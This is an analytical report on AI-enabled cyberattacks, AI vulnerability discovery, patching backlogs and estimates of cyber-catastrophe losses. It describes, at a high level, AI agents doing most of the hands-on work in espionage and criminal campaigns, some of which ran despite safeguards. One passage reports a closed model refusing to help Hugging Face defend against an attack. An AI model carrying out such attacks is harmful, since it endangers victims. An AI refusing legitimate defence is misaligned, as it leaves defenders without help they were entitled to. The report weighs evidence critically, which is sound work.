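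### What 832 banned accounts were doing

AI companies can see some of what people ask their models to do, which gives them evidence about who uses these abilities that tests cannot provide. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combined the user's intent and skill, the model's capacity to help, and the actual or potential impact.

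The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. If about 400 accounts came from each half of the year, a rise this large would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

The way the accounts were selected is a more serious problem. Anthropic studied only the 832 banned accounts it had enough detail to classify. The sample also leaves out people who used other companies' models and those Anthropic failed to catch. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. A high score also doesn't prove that an account caused damage, because it can reflect harm that might have happened.

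Most of these users wanted help before an attack rather than during one. About 69% used Claude to develop their own tools, mainly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. They averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. In the second half of the year, more low- and mid-skilled users sought help with live operations.

A user's apparent skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in that score. This is the study's most direct evidence about less skilled attackers, and it suggests that they could get nearly as much dangerous help as experts. However, Claude graded each user's skill from their requests and use of tools, so an expert who wrote short, careless requests could have looked like a novice.

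### Attacks that AI largely carried out

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The model sometimes reported login details that did not work, so somebody had to check its findings.

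Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software that let the model carry out the stages of an attack one after another. Because the group was state-backed, its case is weak evidence about what individuals can do.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes criminals and lone hackers working in the same way. In one operation, a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. The activist stole records of party members and donors, then built a website where people could look up supporters of the targeted movement by name. The campaign ran for a month on access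 keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, who had to pay for the usage.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, attacked suppliers. One breached an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another attack on a software provider reached thousands of its customers. The MOVEit attack had exposed the same weakness in 2023, but AI helped the attackers understand an unfamiliar system and extract data from it faster.

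A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations included two undergraduates. They were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company, so they were not novices.

Anthropic's cases suggest that one or two people with some technical background can now do the work of a team. They give weaker support to the company's broader conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found and says they are not typical. It also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that its safeguards catch abuse. But it also reports that people still chose the targets and decided how to make money, and that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, which counts against the most alarming reading of the cases.

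Evidence from outside the AI companies came in October 2026. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found a Chinese-speaking hacker's AI control system exposed on the internet and watched it operate. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites since 25 September and had succeeded at more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, was impressed by some of what the agents did.

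The campaign cost roughly $5,000, which is about $4 for each site tried and $50 for each success. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. At an invented wage of $20 an hour, a person would have cost $460 for the same time. An attack is worth trying for money when:

$$sG > c$$

Here *s* is the chance of success, *G* is what a success is worth to the attacker and *c* is the cost of an attempt. When *c* falls from hundreds of dollars to a few, attackers can make money from targets that were previously unprofitable. Small businesses may have unknowingly relied on being unprofitable to attack.

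The damage from this campaign was much less clear than the number of break-ins. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the hack affected a separate site that held only product support information.

Other campaigns caused definite losses. In September the security company Gambit documented a series of AI-driven attacks that breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes an October attack on the coding platform OpenCode that affected 1.4% of its users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700.

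### Why most cybercrime still looks familiar

Far more attacks show no sign of being run by AI. Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of a French telecoms group, tracked 7,500 cases of cyber extortion in the first nine months of 2026. None was an automated attack run by AI, according to *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026). Some of the attackers may have used AI as a tool.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry in 2017, told Wilson that hackers mostly use AI for phishing, or tricking people into handing over their login details. They have little reason to spend time and money on new software flaws when a convincing message works. Attackers got in by using stolen logins or deceiving staff at Change Healthcare and in many of the attacks by Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider, so AI can help criminals without being good at hacking.

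Orange and Anthropic see different parts of an attack, which may explain why Orange's finding seems to conflict with Anthropic's account of the ShinyHunters affiliates, who also practised extortion. Investigators on the victim's side may find much the same traces whether a person or an agent used a stolen password. Anthropic sees what attackers ask its own models to do, but not most other crime. A handful of cases like Anthropic's would also be easy to miss among 7,500. Orange's count is good evidence that AI-run extortion attacks were still rare, but not that there were none.

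*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. It found a lot of interest in AI but little sign that AI had lowered the skill needed to start committing cybercrime. People who could already program used it to check for errors and write routine code. The biggest changes were in work that criminals had already automated, such as running fake social media accounts, and in some romance scams.

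Hughes and colleagues found that beginners considered AI coding tools less useful than ready-made attack programs. Beginners can already buy break-ins, ransomware and money laundering on the criminal market, so the benefit of AI is only what it adds to those services. A test that compares AI with no help at all will overstate that benefit. Hughes and colleagues also found that beginners value the friends and status they gain while learning from other hackers, which a chatbot cannot easily replace.

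Their paper came out in March 2026, before RAND's retest, and it leaves out states and serious organised crime. Agents may since have become more useful to beginners than ready-made programs, because they can write an attack and adjust it for a particular system. Sperisen and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon.

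Hughes and colleagues also considered a more disruptive future, the Stand-Alone Complex, in which one person buys or builds a system that automates the work of a whole criminal gang. They did not find this in their data, but the hacker whom Fagerland watched seven months later was running a system close to this.

### How much safeguards hold back

Safeguards may be part of the reason that criminals' experience of public models differs from AISI's results, which came from tests with safeguards switched off. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting new forms of harm. Anthropic says its September report includes no cyberattack that used its most capable models, which have stricter protections. But every attack in the report that used Claude happened despite some safeguards, and Anthropic stopped many of them only after there were already victims.

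Attackers can also use *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that these models were catching up with the best closed ones on cyber tasks. In its 2025 tests they had been 6 to 10 months behind. The institute did not know whether open models would match the more recent jump in ability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they lag by less than a year, safeguards on closed models mainly delay attackers' access to the same abilities.

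Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. When an AI agent attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the company first asked a closed model for help defending itself, but the model refused. According to Forlini, Hugging Face then used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai to help fend off the attack.

### Ability, use and harm

| Evidence | Concerns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
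| RAND trial, 2025–26 | Ability of people with chatbots | The models are out of date |
| RAND retest, 2026 | Ability of AI agents | No novices and no defenders |
| AISI ranges, 2026 | Ability of AI agents | No security team, safeguards off |
| 832 banned accounts | Use | One company's selection |
| Criminal forums | Use | Mostly predates capable agents |
| Orange's extortion cases | Use | AI's role may be invisible |
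| Anthropic's and NorForge's cases | Use and some harm | Unusual cases, losses often unknown |

The tests leave little doubt that a cheap agent can do work that most people using chatbots in 2025 could not. The evidence on whether criminals use AI this way is mixed, because adoption takes time and they already have methods that work. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told Wilson that the danger is smaller than people like to imagine but greater than most realise. He thinks that talk of theoretical worst cases, such as swarms of agents taking over the internet, distracts from the actual danger.

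Harm is the hardest to measure, because it means comparing what happened with what the same attackers would have done without AI. Orange's figures allow a rough check by comparing recent growth with earlier growth. Cases of extortion grew from about 1,500 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2025, an average of 36% a year. At the pace of the first nine months, 2026 will end with about 10,000 cases, 41% more than 2025. That growth is only slightly faster than before, so the number of cases does not yet show a large effect of AI. These figures don't measure how much each victim lost.

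AI could add to the risk of a cascade mainly by helping more people get into suppliers that many organisations share. The ShinyHunters affiliates got into such suppliers, but they copied data and did not interrupt the services the suppliers' customers relied on. No attack carried out largely by AI is publicly known to have stopped an essential service.

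## AI and the race between finding software flaws and repairing them

AI models now find software vulnerabilities faster than people can repair them. Whether this makes a large attack more or less likely depends mostly on what happens after a vulnerability is found.

### The life of a vulnerability

Most vulnerabilities begin as programming mistakes, and some go unnoticed for decades. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let an outsider crash machines over a network.

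A researcher who finds a flaw normally reports it privately to the software's developers so they can write a patch before attackers learn of the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the industry convention is for the finder to publish the details 90 days after the discovery, or about 45 days after the patch if the developers finish sooner. Those 45 days give users time to install the patch.

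A patch protects only the machines that install it. It can also help attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old and new versions to see what the developers changed. For many machines, the most dangerous period therefore starts when the patch comes out.

Attackers have become much quicker to exploit software flaws. According to Mandiant, the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days for flaws first exploited in 2018 and 2019 to five days for those first exploited in 2023. Of the 138 flaws in the 2023 count, attackers had exploited 97 before a patch existed.

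Most organisations take longer than five days to patch a flaw. Verizon's 2024 study of data breaches found that they took about 55 days to patch half of the critical flaws attackers were known to be using, and that 8% were still unpatched after a year.

A simple model shows how large the gap is. If owners patch half of the remaining machines every *h* days, the share still open *t* days after the patch comes out is:

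$$U(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

With *h* at 55 days, the model predicts that 94% of machines are still vulnerable on day five, 32% after three months and 1% after a year. Verizon's one-year figure is higher, at 8%, because some owners hardly ever update their machines. Both companies' figures predate AI models that are good at finding flaws, so attackers may now be even faster.

### How many flaws AI has found, and how many people have repaired

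On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. The company said that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave early access to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. The aim was to give them time to repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

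By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

Wilson reports that in August, American researchers outside the programme used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind 70% of all websites. The flaws had gone undetected for more than a decade.

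The best public record of repairs covers the open-source software that Anthropic searched itself. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for all levels of severity, as of 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
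| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws in these reports, or about 12%. The reports went to 680 projects, and 3,225 of the reports had not gone through the outside check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it, so some of the patched flaws may still be open in practice.

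The speed of repair is limited by how fast people can work. Security firms have to reproduce each flaw before reporting it, and maintainers, many of them volunteers, then need two weeks on average to patch a serious one. Some maintainers told Anthropic that they could not keep up and asked it to send reports more slowly.

Companies can patch code they own faster. Business customers used a public Claude model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of a tool that Anthropic released in the spring. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to companies not having to go through volunteer maintainers. The table doesn't include these repairs. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products.

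The harshest public assessment is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's item-by-item ledger, about a third of Anthropic's headline figure. Between 8 September and 2 November, total findings rose by 11,813, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15.

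VulnCheck also questions how many of the findings matter. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, with nine still to assess. Anthropic says 94.2% of findings prove real, but that figure comes from firms it hired and includes bugs that maintainers may never bother to fix. One project's experience cannot show that the figure is wrong, but it does show that a real bug is not always useful to an attacker.

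By VulnCheck's count, attackers had used two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. However, the number would also be low if developers were repairing flaws before attackers found them, so it is weak evidence of what would have happened without the programme.

Anthropic has since promised, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, to move its support gradually from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting patches installed. In October the company reorganised defenders' access into three tiers, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. It also plans to cut the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A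 shorter deadline puts pressure on developers to act, but it gives volunteers who are already behind less time before the details become public.

### The outages of November 2026

Several American computer systems failed within a week in November 2026. Microsoft's email service went down on Thursday 12 November, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted most flights the next day. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) recounts that by the following Tuesday, customers of five large banks had struggled to reach their accounts, United Airlines had delayed flights, Apple's online services had faltered, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) had gone down. US officials said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or malicious.

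A hidden defect in Windows caused the Microsoft 365 outage. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says the defect affected only a configuration used by the company's email service. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, traces the outage to a July update for the servers through which email traffic enters. Microsoft had tested the update under load, but mainly on less powerful machines, where the problem was milder.

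The update had been running for more than three months when three conditions coincided: nearly 14% of the servers were out of service, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved onto the email servers, and North American demand was at its peak. In its preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue the day before, but in its later report it attributed the shortfall to planned maintenance.

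When one server froze, its traffic moved to the others, and the extra load froze them too. If a share *f* of the servers is out and the rest divide the traffic evenly, the load on each is multiplied by:

$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Losing 14% of the servers adds 16% to the load on each of the others, and losing 80% multiplies the load by five. Within two hours, more than 80% of Microsoft's servers had stopped responding. Moving traffic away from a broken server normally keeps a service running, but these servers all had the same defect, so moving the traffic spread the failure.

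Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. The faulty change was also months old, so engineers could not just undo the latest one. They had to write a new update that restored the earlier code.

The FAA's trouble began when technicians in El Dorado, Arkansas, installed a new router, a device that directs network traffic, on 13 November despite problems with its configuration. They had tried and failed to install it on 21 October. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports testimony by the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, that the installation and a flaw in a fibre-optic line together set off a flood of messages. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights.

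The halt lasted more than four hours, longer than any since the attacks of September 2001. About 12,462 flights were cancelled, though the FAA says the halt did not directly cause all of them. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, puts the flood at roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Most modern equipment could easily handle that load, which supports the government's complaint that much of the network is too old.

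The companies involved dispute who was at fault. The contractor L3Harris says that two types of router were incompatible and that a switch from copper to fibre made the problem worse. The router's manufacturer says the device worked as the installer had configured it. President Trump blamed "very, very old equipment that had a heart attack". All these accounts describe an equipment upgrade that went wrong. On the night of the halt, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said there was no indication of a cyberattack, according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026).

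A different explanation links the week's outages to AI. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun story based on three anonymous sources. They said Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that organisations were rushing to repair flaws found by AI, and that the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Wilson attributes much the same view to US officials, but other officials told reporters that the outages were unrelated to one another.

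This explanation does not fit the two best-documented cases. The update behind Microsoft's outage was over three months old, so it was not a patch rushed out that week, and the FAA was replacing hardware. The explanation is harder to rule out for the banks and the NSA, but the evidence there is a second-hand account of private conversations. Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase both belong to Project Glasswing, which makes the explanation plausible but does not confirm it.

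The pressure to patch has grown. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If the chance that a fix breaks something stays the same, about eight times as many fixes will cause about eight times as many breakages, and the chance may rise if engineers have less time to test each fix. Waiting for better tests leaves machines open to attackers. But a faulty security update can do a great deal of harm even without an attacker, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

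### Whom faster discovery helps

Developers have several advantages over an attacker who uses the same AI model. They can read their own products' source code, which outsiders usually cannot do for commercial software. They can also search a new version for flaws before releasing it, and any they remove then never have to be patched on users' machines. Once they write a repair, every customer can use it. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to eventually make software much safer for these reasons, but it is more worried about the period before then.

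Attackers have the advantage that they need only one open flaw. Suppose that defenders have closed a share *s* of the flaws in a system and that an attacker independently finds *k* of the original flaws. The chance that at least one of them is still open is:

$$P = 1 - s^k$$

If defenders have closed 99% of the flaws, an attacker who finds one has a 1% chance of being able to use it, but an attacker who finds 50 has about a 39% chance of being able to use at least one. These numbers are invented, but they show why making flaws easier to find can help an attacker even against a careful defender.

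The formula is too pessimistic if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, because defenders will already have fixed most of the flaws an attacker finds. There is some evidence that discoveries overlap. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates among Anthropic's findings and expects the number to grow as other people find and fix the same flaws first. But overlap also makes it more likely that an attacker will find a flaw that defenders know about and have not yet patched.

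The speed of repair matters as much as the number of flaws. A cloud company can patch its own servers without asking its customers to do anything, but the owner of an old refrigeration controller may have no patch to install, as shops in Europe found in 2026. If nobody will update a device, each published flaw gives attackers a permanent advantage, though defenders can still protect the device by disconnecting it from the internet.

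Even installing patches promptly can be risky when systems depend on one another. Emerson Brooking told Skinner that AI tools for defenders do not necessarily improve stability, because any repair may knock dependent systems offline.

Project Glasswing gave its partners only a short head start, because OpenAI's models caught up with Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's tests within months. Rules about access also restrict researchers more than criminals. For example, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers closed-source software only where the company has permission to examine it.

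Wilson found little evidence that the average hacker was using AI to exploit zero-days on a large scale. Marcus Hutchins suspects that China, Russia and the United States are stockpiling the best zero-days, which would not show up in any count of attacks. Systems that organisations have not yet patched are probably a more important opportunity for a small group, because an AI agent can help turn a published patch into a working attack without finding a new flaw.

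AI probably favours defenders where one company controls the code and the updates, and attackers where patches depend on tired volunteers or neglectful owners. A cascade can start in either kind of system. The balance will also change as organisations learn to repair flaws faster, but Robert Lee of Dragos told Wilson that although defenders could win, he did not expect them to.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

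Another approach is to prove that a program cannot contain certain flaws. Engineers state a property mathematically, such as that the program never reads memory outside its permitted area. A person or AI model then writes a proof, and a separate program checks every step. The writer need not be trustworthy, because the checker rejects false steps. A proof can cover every input that meets its conditions, whereas tests try only a limited number.

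Proving software correct has long taken too much work for most programs. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years.

A proof about a program covers only the property that the engineers stated, so a program proven to have no memory errors may still have other kinds of flaws. If the proof assumes that inputs stay below a certain size, it does not apply to larger ones.

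Any such proof also relies on assumptions about the hardware and the tools that turn source code into a running program. A valid proof can still leave a flaw in place if the property it proves was stated incorrectly, and a change to the code may require a new proof. Intruders with a stolen password can often get in without exploiting a software flaw, as they did at Change Healthcare.

A proof for a heavily used package could still protect many organisations from a common-cause failure, as long as they installed the version it covers.

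## How large a single event could be

NotPetya, the costliest cyberattack of the past ten years by most estimates, caused about $10 billion in damage. The most extreme scenario from the London insurance market Lloyd's (2023) would cost $16 trillion, or 1,600 times as much. The realistic limit is hard to place between these two figures because the estimates for past events are less reliable than they appear and nothing like the scenarios has ever happened.

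### The record since 1998

Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral candidate at the University of Kent, has compiled what he calls the first database of losses from cyber catastrophes. An event qualifies if it cost at least $800 million, adjusted for inflation, and affected a significant number of victims. He chose $800 million instead of $1 billion because the lower threshold adds two events to a short list.

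The second condition excludes the breach at the credit agency Equifax, which cost $1.4 billion but hit only one company. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (Johansmeyer, 2026) also excludes the 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover, although that attack affected more than 5,000 organisations. The line is hard to draw, because the list includes the attack on Change Healthcare, which was also a single company that many others depended on.

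*Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (Johansmeyer, 2024) listed 21 cyber catastrophes since 1998, with losses of $310.4 billion. Johansmeyer's later *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* raised the total to $326.4 billion for 1998 to 2024. It added MOVEit, Change Healthcare, the CrowdStrike accident and an attack on CDK, a supplier to American car dealers. These four events accounted for only $5.7 billion of the increase, and most of the rest was inflation.

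The newest version, in Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026), lists 24 events with total losses of about $356 billion in 2025 dollars. The 14 events from 1998 to 2004 account for $293 billion (82%) of that, and the ten since then for $63 billion.

Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts the losses from state attacks at $40 billion, about 11% of the total. It does not name the events, but the losses from three in the newest list add up to almost exactly that amount: NotPetya, WannaCry and Yaha, a 2003 outbreak that grew out of the India-Pakistan conflict. Yaha, for which he found only one estimate, accounts for more than half of that sum. NotPetya and WannaCry make up 29% of the losses from events since 2005.

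### How far the early figures can be trusted

Four outbreaks that spread by email between 2000 and 2004 make up 61% of the total. The table compares them with three later events.

| Event | Published estimates | Figure Johansmeyer chose | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig, 2003 | $30–37.1 billion | $37 billion | $73 billion |
| MyDoom, 2004 | $4–38.5 billion | $38 billion | $72.8 billion |
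| Klez, 2001 | $9–19.8 billion | $18.9 billion | $39.6 billion |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | $7.7–15.5 billion | $15 billion | $32.3 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $3–57 billion | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| MOVEit, 2023 | $1–15.8 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $1–5.4 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.7 billion |

Many of the sources are lists of famous viruses that companies and magazines published to attract readers, and the lists often seem to copy one another. For the worms SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, Johansmeyer chose figures at or near those of the security firm mi2g. These four events make up 57% of the total. The firm gave no method with its estimates, and critics accused it of spreading fear. Johansmeyer makes the strange inference that this criticism is perhaps the best sign of the firm's credibility.

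He also set aside the FBI's $80 million estimate for the 1999 Melissa virus as an outlier and used $1.3 billion. ILOVEYOU would not have made the list at $100 million, the lowest estimate that GAO reported for it.

For recent events, Johansmeyer tends to use low figures. The high estimates for MOVEit come from multiplying the number of stolen records by a standard cost of $165. He reasonably rejected them because they imply that one fairly small reinsurer lost nearly 80% of a year's life and health premiums, and because insurers told him the whole event cost less than $1 billion. His figure for CrowdStrike is less convincing, because it is under a third of Parametrix's estimate for the Fortune 500 alone. His $1.6 billion figure for Change Healthcare is the top of UnitedHealth's forecast of its own costs, so it leaves out the losses of hospitals and doctors.

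These choices may exaggerate how far losses have fallen. A rough test is to use the lowest published estimate for each of the four email outbreaks and the highest for MOVEit and CrowdStrike. The total for 1998 to 2004 then drops from $293 billion to about $178 billion, and the total for the next 20 years rises from $63 billion to about $82 billion. Average losses still fall, from $25 billion a year in the first period to $4 billion in the second, although this test cannot detect an error that every source copied.

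The early figures are too uncertain to rank individual events. In the table, a student's email virus cost more than twice as much as an attack by Russian military intelligence, but these figures don't reliably show that one person has already caused more damage than a state.

### Scenarios from Lloyd's and others

Insurers also model events that have not happened, because they need to know how many customers could claim at once. In the best-known scenario, which Lloyd's published with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies in 2023, an attack on a major payments system disrupts business around the world. The estimated loss is $3.5 trillion of global GDP over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. This is an average of three versions of the scenario, weighted by likelihood, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion in the mildest to $16 trillion in the most extreme.

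World output over five years is roughly $525 trillion, so the average loss would be about 0.7% of that and the most extreme about 3%. Both are far below the halving of world output in Bostrom's threshold.

Lloyd's gives the three versions a combined chance of 3.94% in the next five years. Multiplying that by $3.5 trillion gives the $140 billion that it calls the expected loss. However, it also describes the mildest version, with its 3.32% chance, as a 1-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16% chance of happening in five years. A 3.32% chance in five years corresponds to about one event in 150 years. The $140 billion could therefore be the expected loss for five years or for a single year. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* notes that Lloyd's does not consider the scenario likely.

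Other scenarios produce much smaller losses. In 2017 Lloyd's estimated that a hack that took down a cloud provider would cost $53 billion, according to Security Magazine. The University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy* describes a scenario in which ransomware hits 600,000 businesses within a day. A 2015 Lloyd's study put the loss from a cyberattack that blacked out the northeastern United States at $243 billion to more than $1 trillion.

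Martin Eling, an insurance economist writing for the American Academy of Actuaries, ran six scenarios through one model of the US economy to make the results comparable. The failure of a cloud provider cost the least, at $0.54 billion to $1.26 billion. An attack on hospitals cost the most, at $6.2 billion to $62.1 billion, which is at most 0.3% of US GDP.

Some models estimate only what insurers would pay. *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (Pain, 2023) compares three commercial models' estimates of the loss that insurers worldwide should expect to reach or exceed once in 200 years. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2025) estimates that the 1-in-100-year insured loss for the United States is two and a half to three times what NotPetya cost insurers.

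| Estimate | Main assumption | Loss | What the loss covers | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, 2023 | Attack on a payments system | $3.5 trillion ($2.2–16 trillion) | World GDP over five years | 3.94% in five years |
| University of Delaware, 2019 scenario | Ransomware at 600,000 businesses | Almost $200 billion | World economy | – |
| Security Magazine, 2017 scenario | Cloud provider taken down | $53 billion ($15–121 billion) | Economic losses | – |
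| American Academy of Actuaries | Six separate events | $0.5–62 billion | US economy until recovery | – |
| Pain | Many insured firms hit at once | $16–33 billion | Insurers worldwide | 0.5% a year |
| Guy Carpenter | Many insured firms hit at once | $9.9 billion | US insurers | 1% a year |

### Why estimates can differ tenfold

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Insurers covered only about $3 billion of the $10 billion in losses from NotPetya, for example, so estimates of insured and economic losses can differ threefold even when they describe the same event.

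The rest comes largely from assumptions that multiply one another. Suppose that an industry produces output worth *Y* a day, an attack stops a share *q* of it, and production recovers steadily over *T* days. If losses at other firms raise the total by a factor *m*, the loss is:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\, m\, Y q T$$

Two modellers may agree on *Y*, which they can look up. But if one assumes values of *q*, *T* and *m* that are each 2.2 times the other's, their results differ by a factor of 2.2³, or more than ten. Both may be reasonable, because hardly any past events are large enough to test the assumptions. Eling's range for hospitals is tenfold because it depends on similarly uncertain assumptions about how much stops at first and how quickly it recovers.

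The two cloud scenarios differ even more. The 2017 figure from Lloyd's is at least 40 times Eling's, although his covers only the United States. Eling's figure looks too low. Amazon's outage in October 2025 was over within a day, but its estimated direct cost to US companies was at least $500 million, which is within or close to his range for a prolonged outage.

The commercial models also differ on what counts as one event and which costs a policy covers. For a 1-in-50-year event, their estimates of global losses range from $6 billion to $24 billion. These estimates have moved closer together over the years, but that doesn't independently confirm them. According to Pain's report, they converged partly because the companies adjust their models to fit the insurance market's opinions.

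Insurance prices are also a poor guide to how large a single event could be. Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, reports that cyber cover was still getting cheaper in October 2026, when the head of JPMorgan Chase was warning that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold. Insurers limit what they cover and how much they will pay, so a low price may only mean that others would bear the worst losses. Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, reports that the reinsurer considers extreme cyber losses across many customers too large for private companies to carry.

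### Heavy tails and a short record

Johansmeyer finds the $3.5 trillion scenario hard to believe because it would be more than ten times the combined losses from all the events on his first list. This would be a strong objection if losses varied the way people's heights do. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, so a few hundred measurements give a good idea of the maximum. The sizes of wars and earthquakes instead follow *heavy-tailed* distributions, in which very large cases are rare but much more common than they are for heights, and a single new one can exceed everything before it.

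Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tested whether cyber events do too. Johansmeyer's list is too short for such a test, so they looked for smaller events, the "kittens" of the title, in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. An AI model sorted the claims and found more than 150 events with at least two victims each. The researchers used the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year, as a stand-in for the size of the loss. The results fitted a *power law*, in which the chance that an event exceeds size *x* is:

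$$P(X > x) \propto x^{-(\alpha - 1)}, \qquad \alpha \approx 1.74$$

An event ten times as large is therefore about 5.5 (10^0.74) times as rare. Size grows faster than frequency falls, so each tenfold step up in size adds about 1.8 times as much to the average annual loss as the step below. Under such a law, most of the long-run loss comes from events that are probably missing from a short record.

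The researchers fitted the law to 10,000 random resamplings of their data and calculated how often events at least as large as MOVEit, or at least some multiple of its size, would occur. They valued MOVEit at $2 billion, a deliberately high estimate.

| Size compared with MOVEit | Loss | Average time between events | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | $2 billion | 4 years | 3 years |
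| 10 times | $20 billion | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | $200 billion | 206 years | 621 years |
| 1,000 times | $2 trillion | 906 years | 4,486 years |

The standard deviations are so large that the last two rows are little more than guesses. Averaging the times between events also makes big events look rarer than averaging their yearly probabilities would. If half of the fits gave one event in 50 years and half gave one in 1,000, the average time would be 525 years, but the average probability would be about 1% a year, or one event in 95 years.

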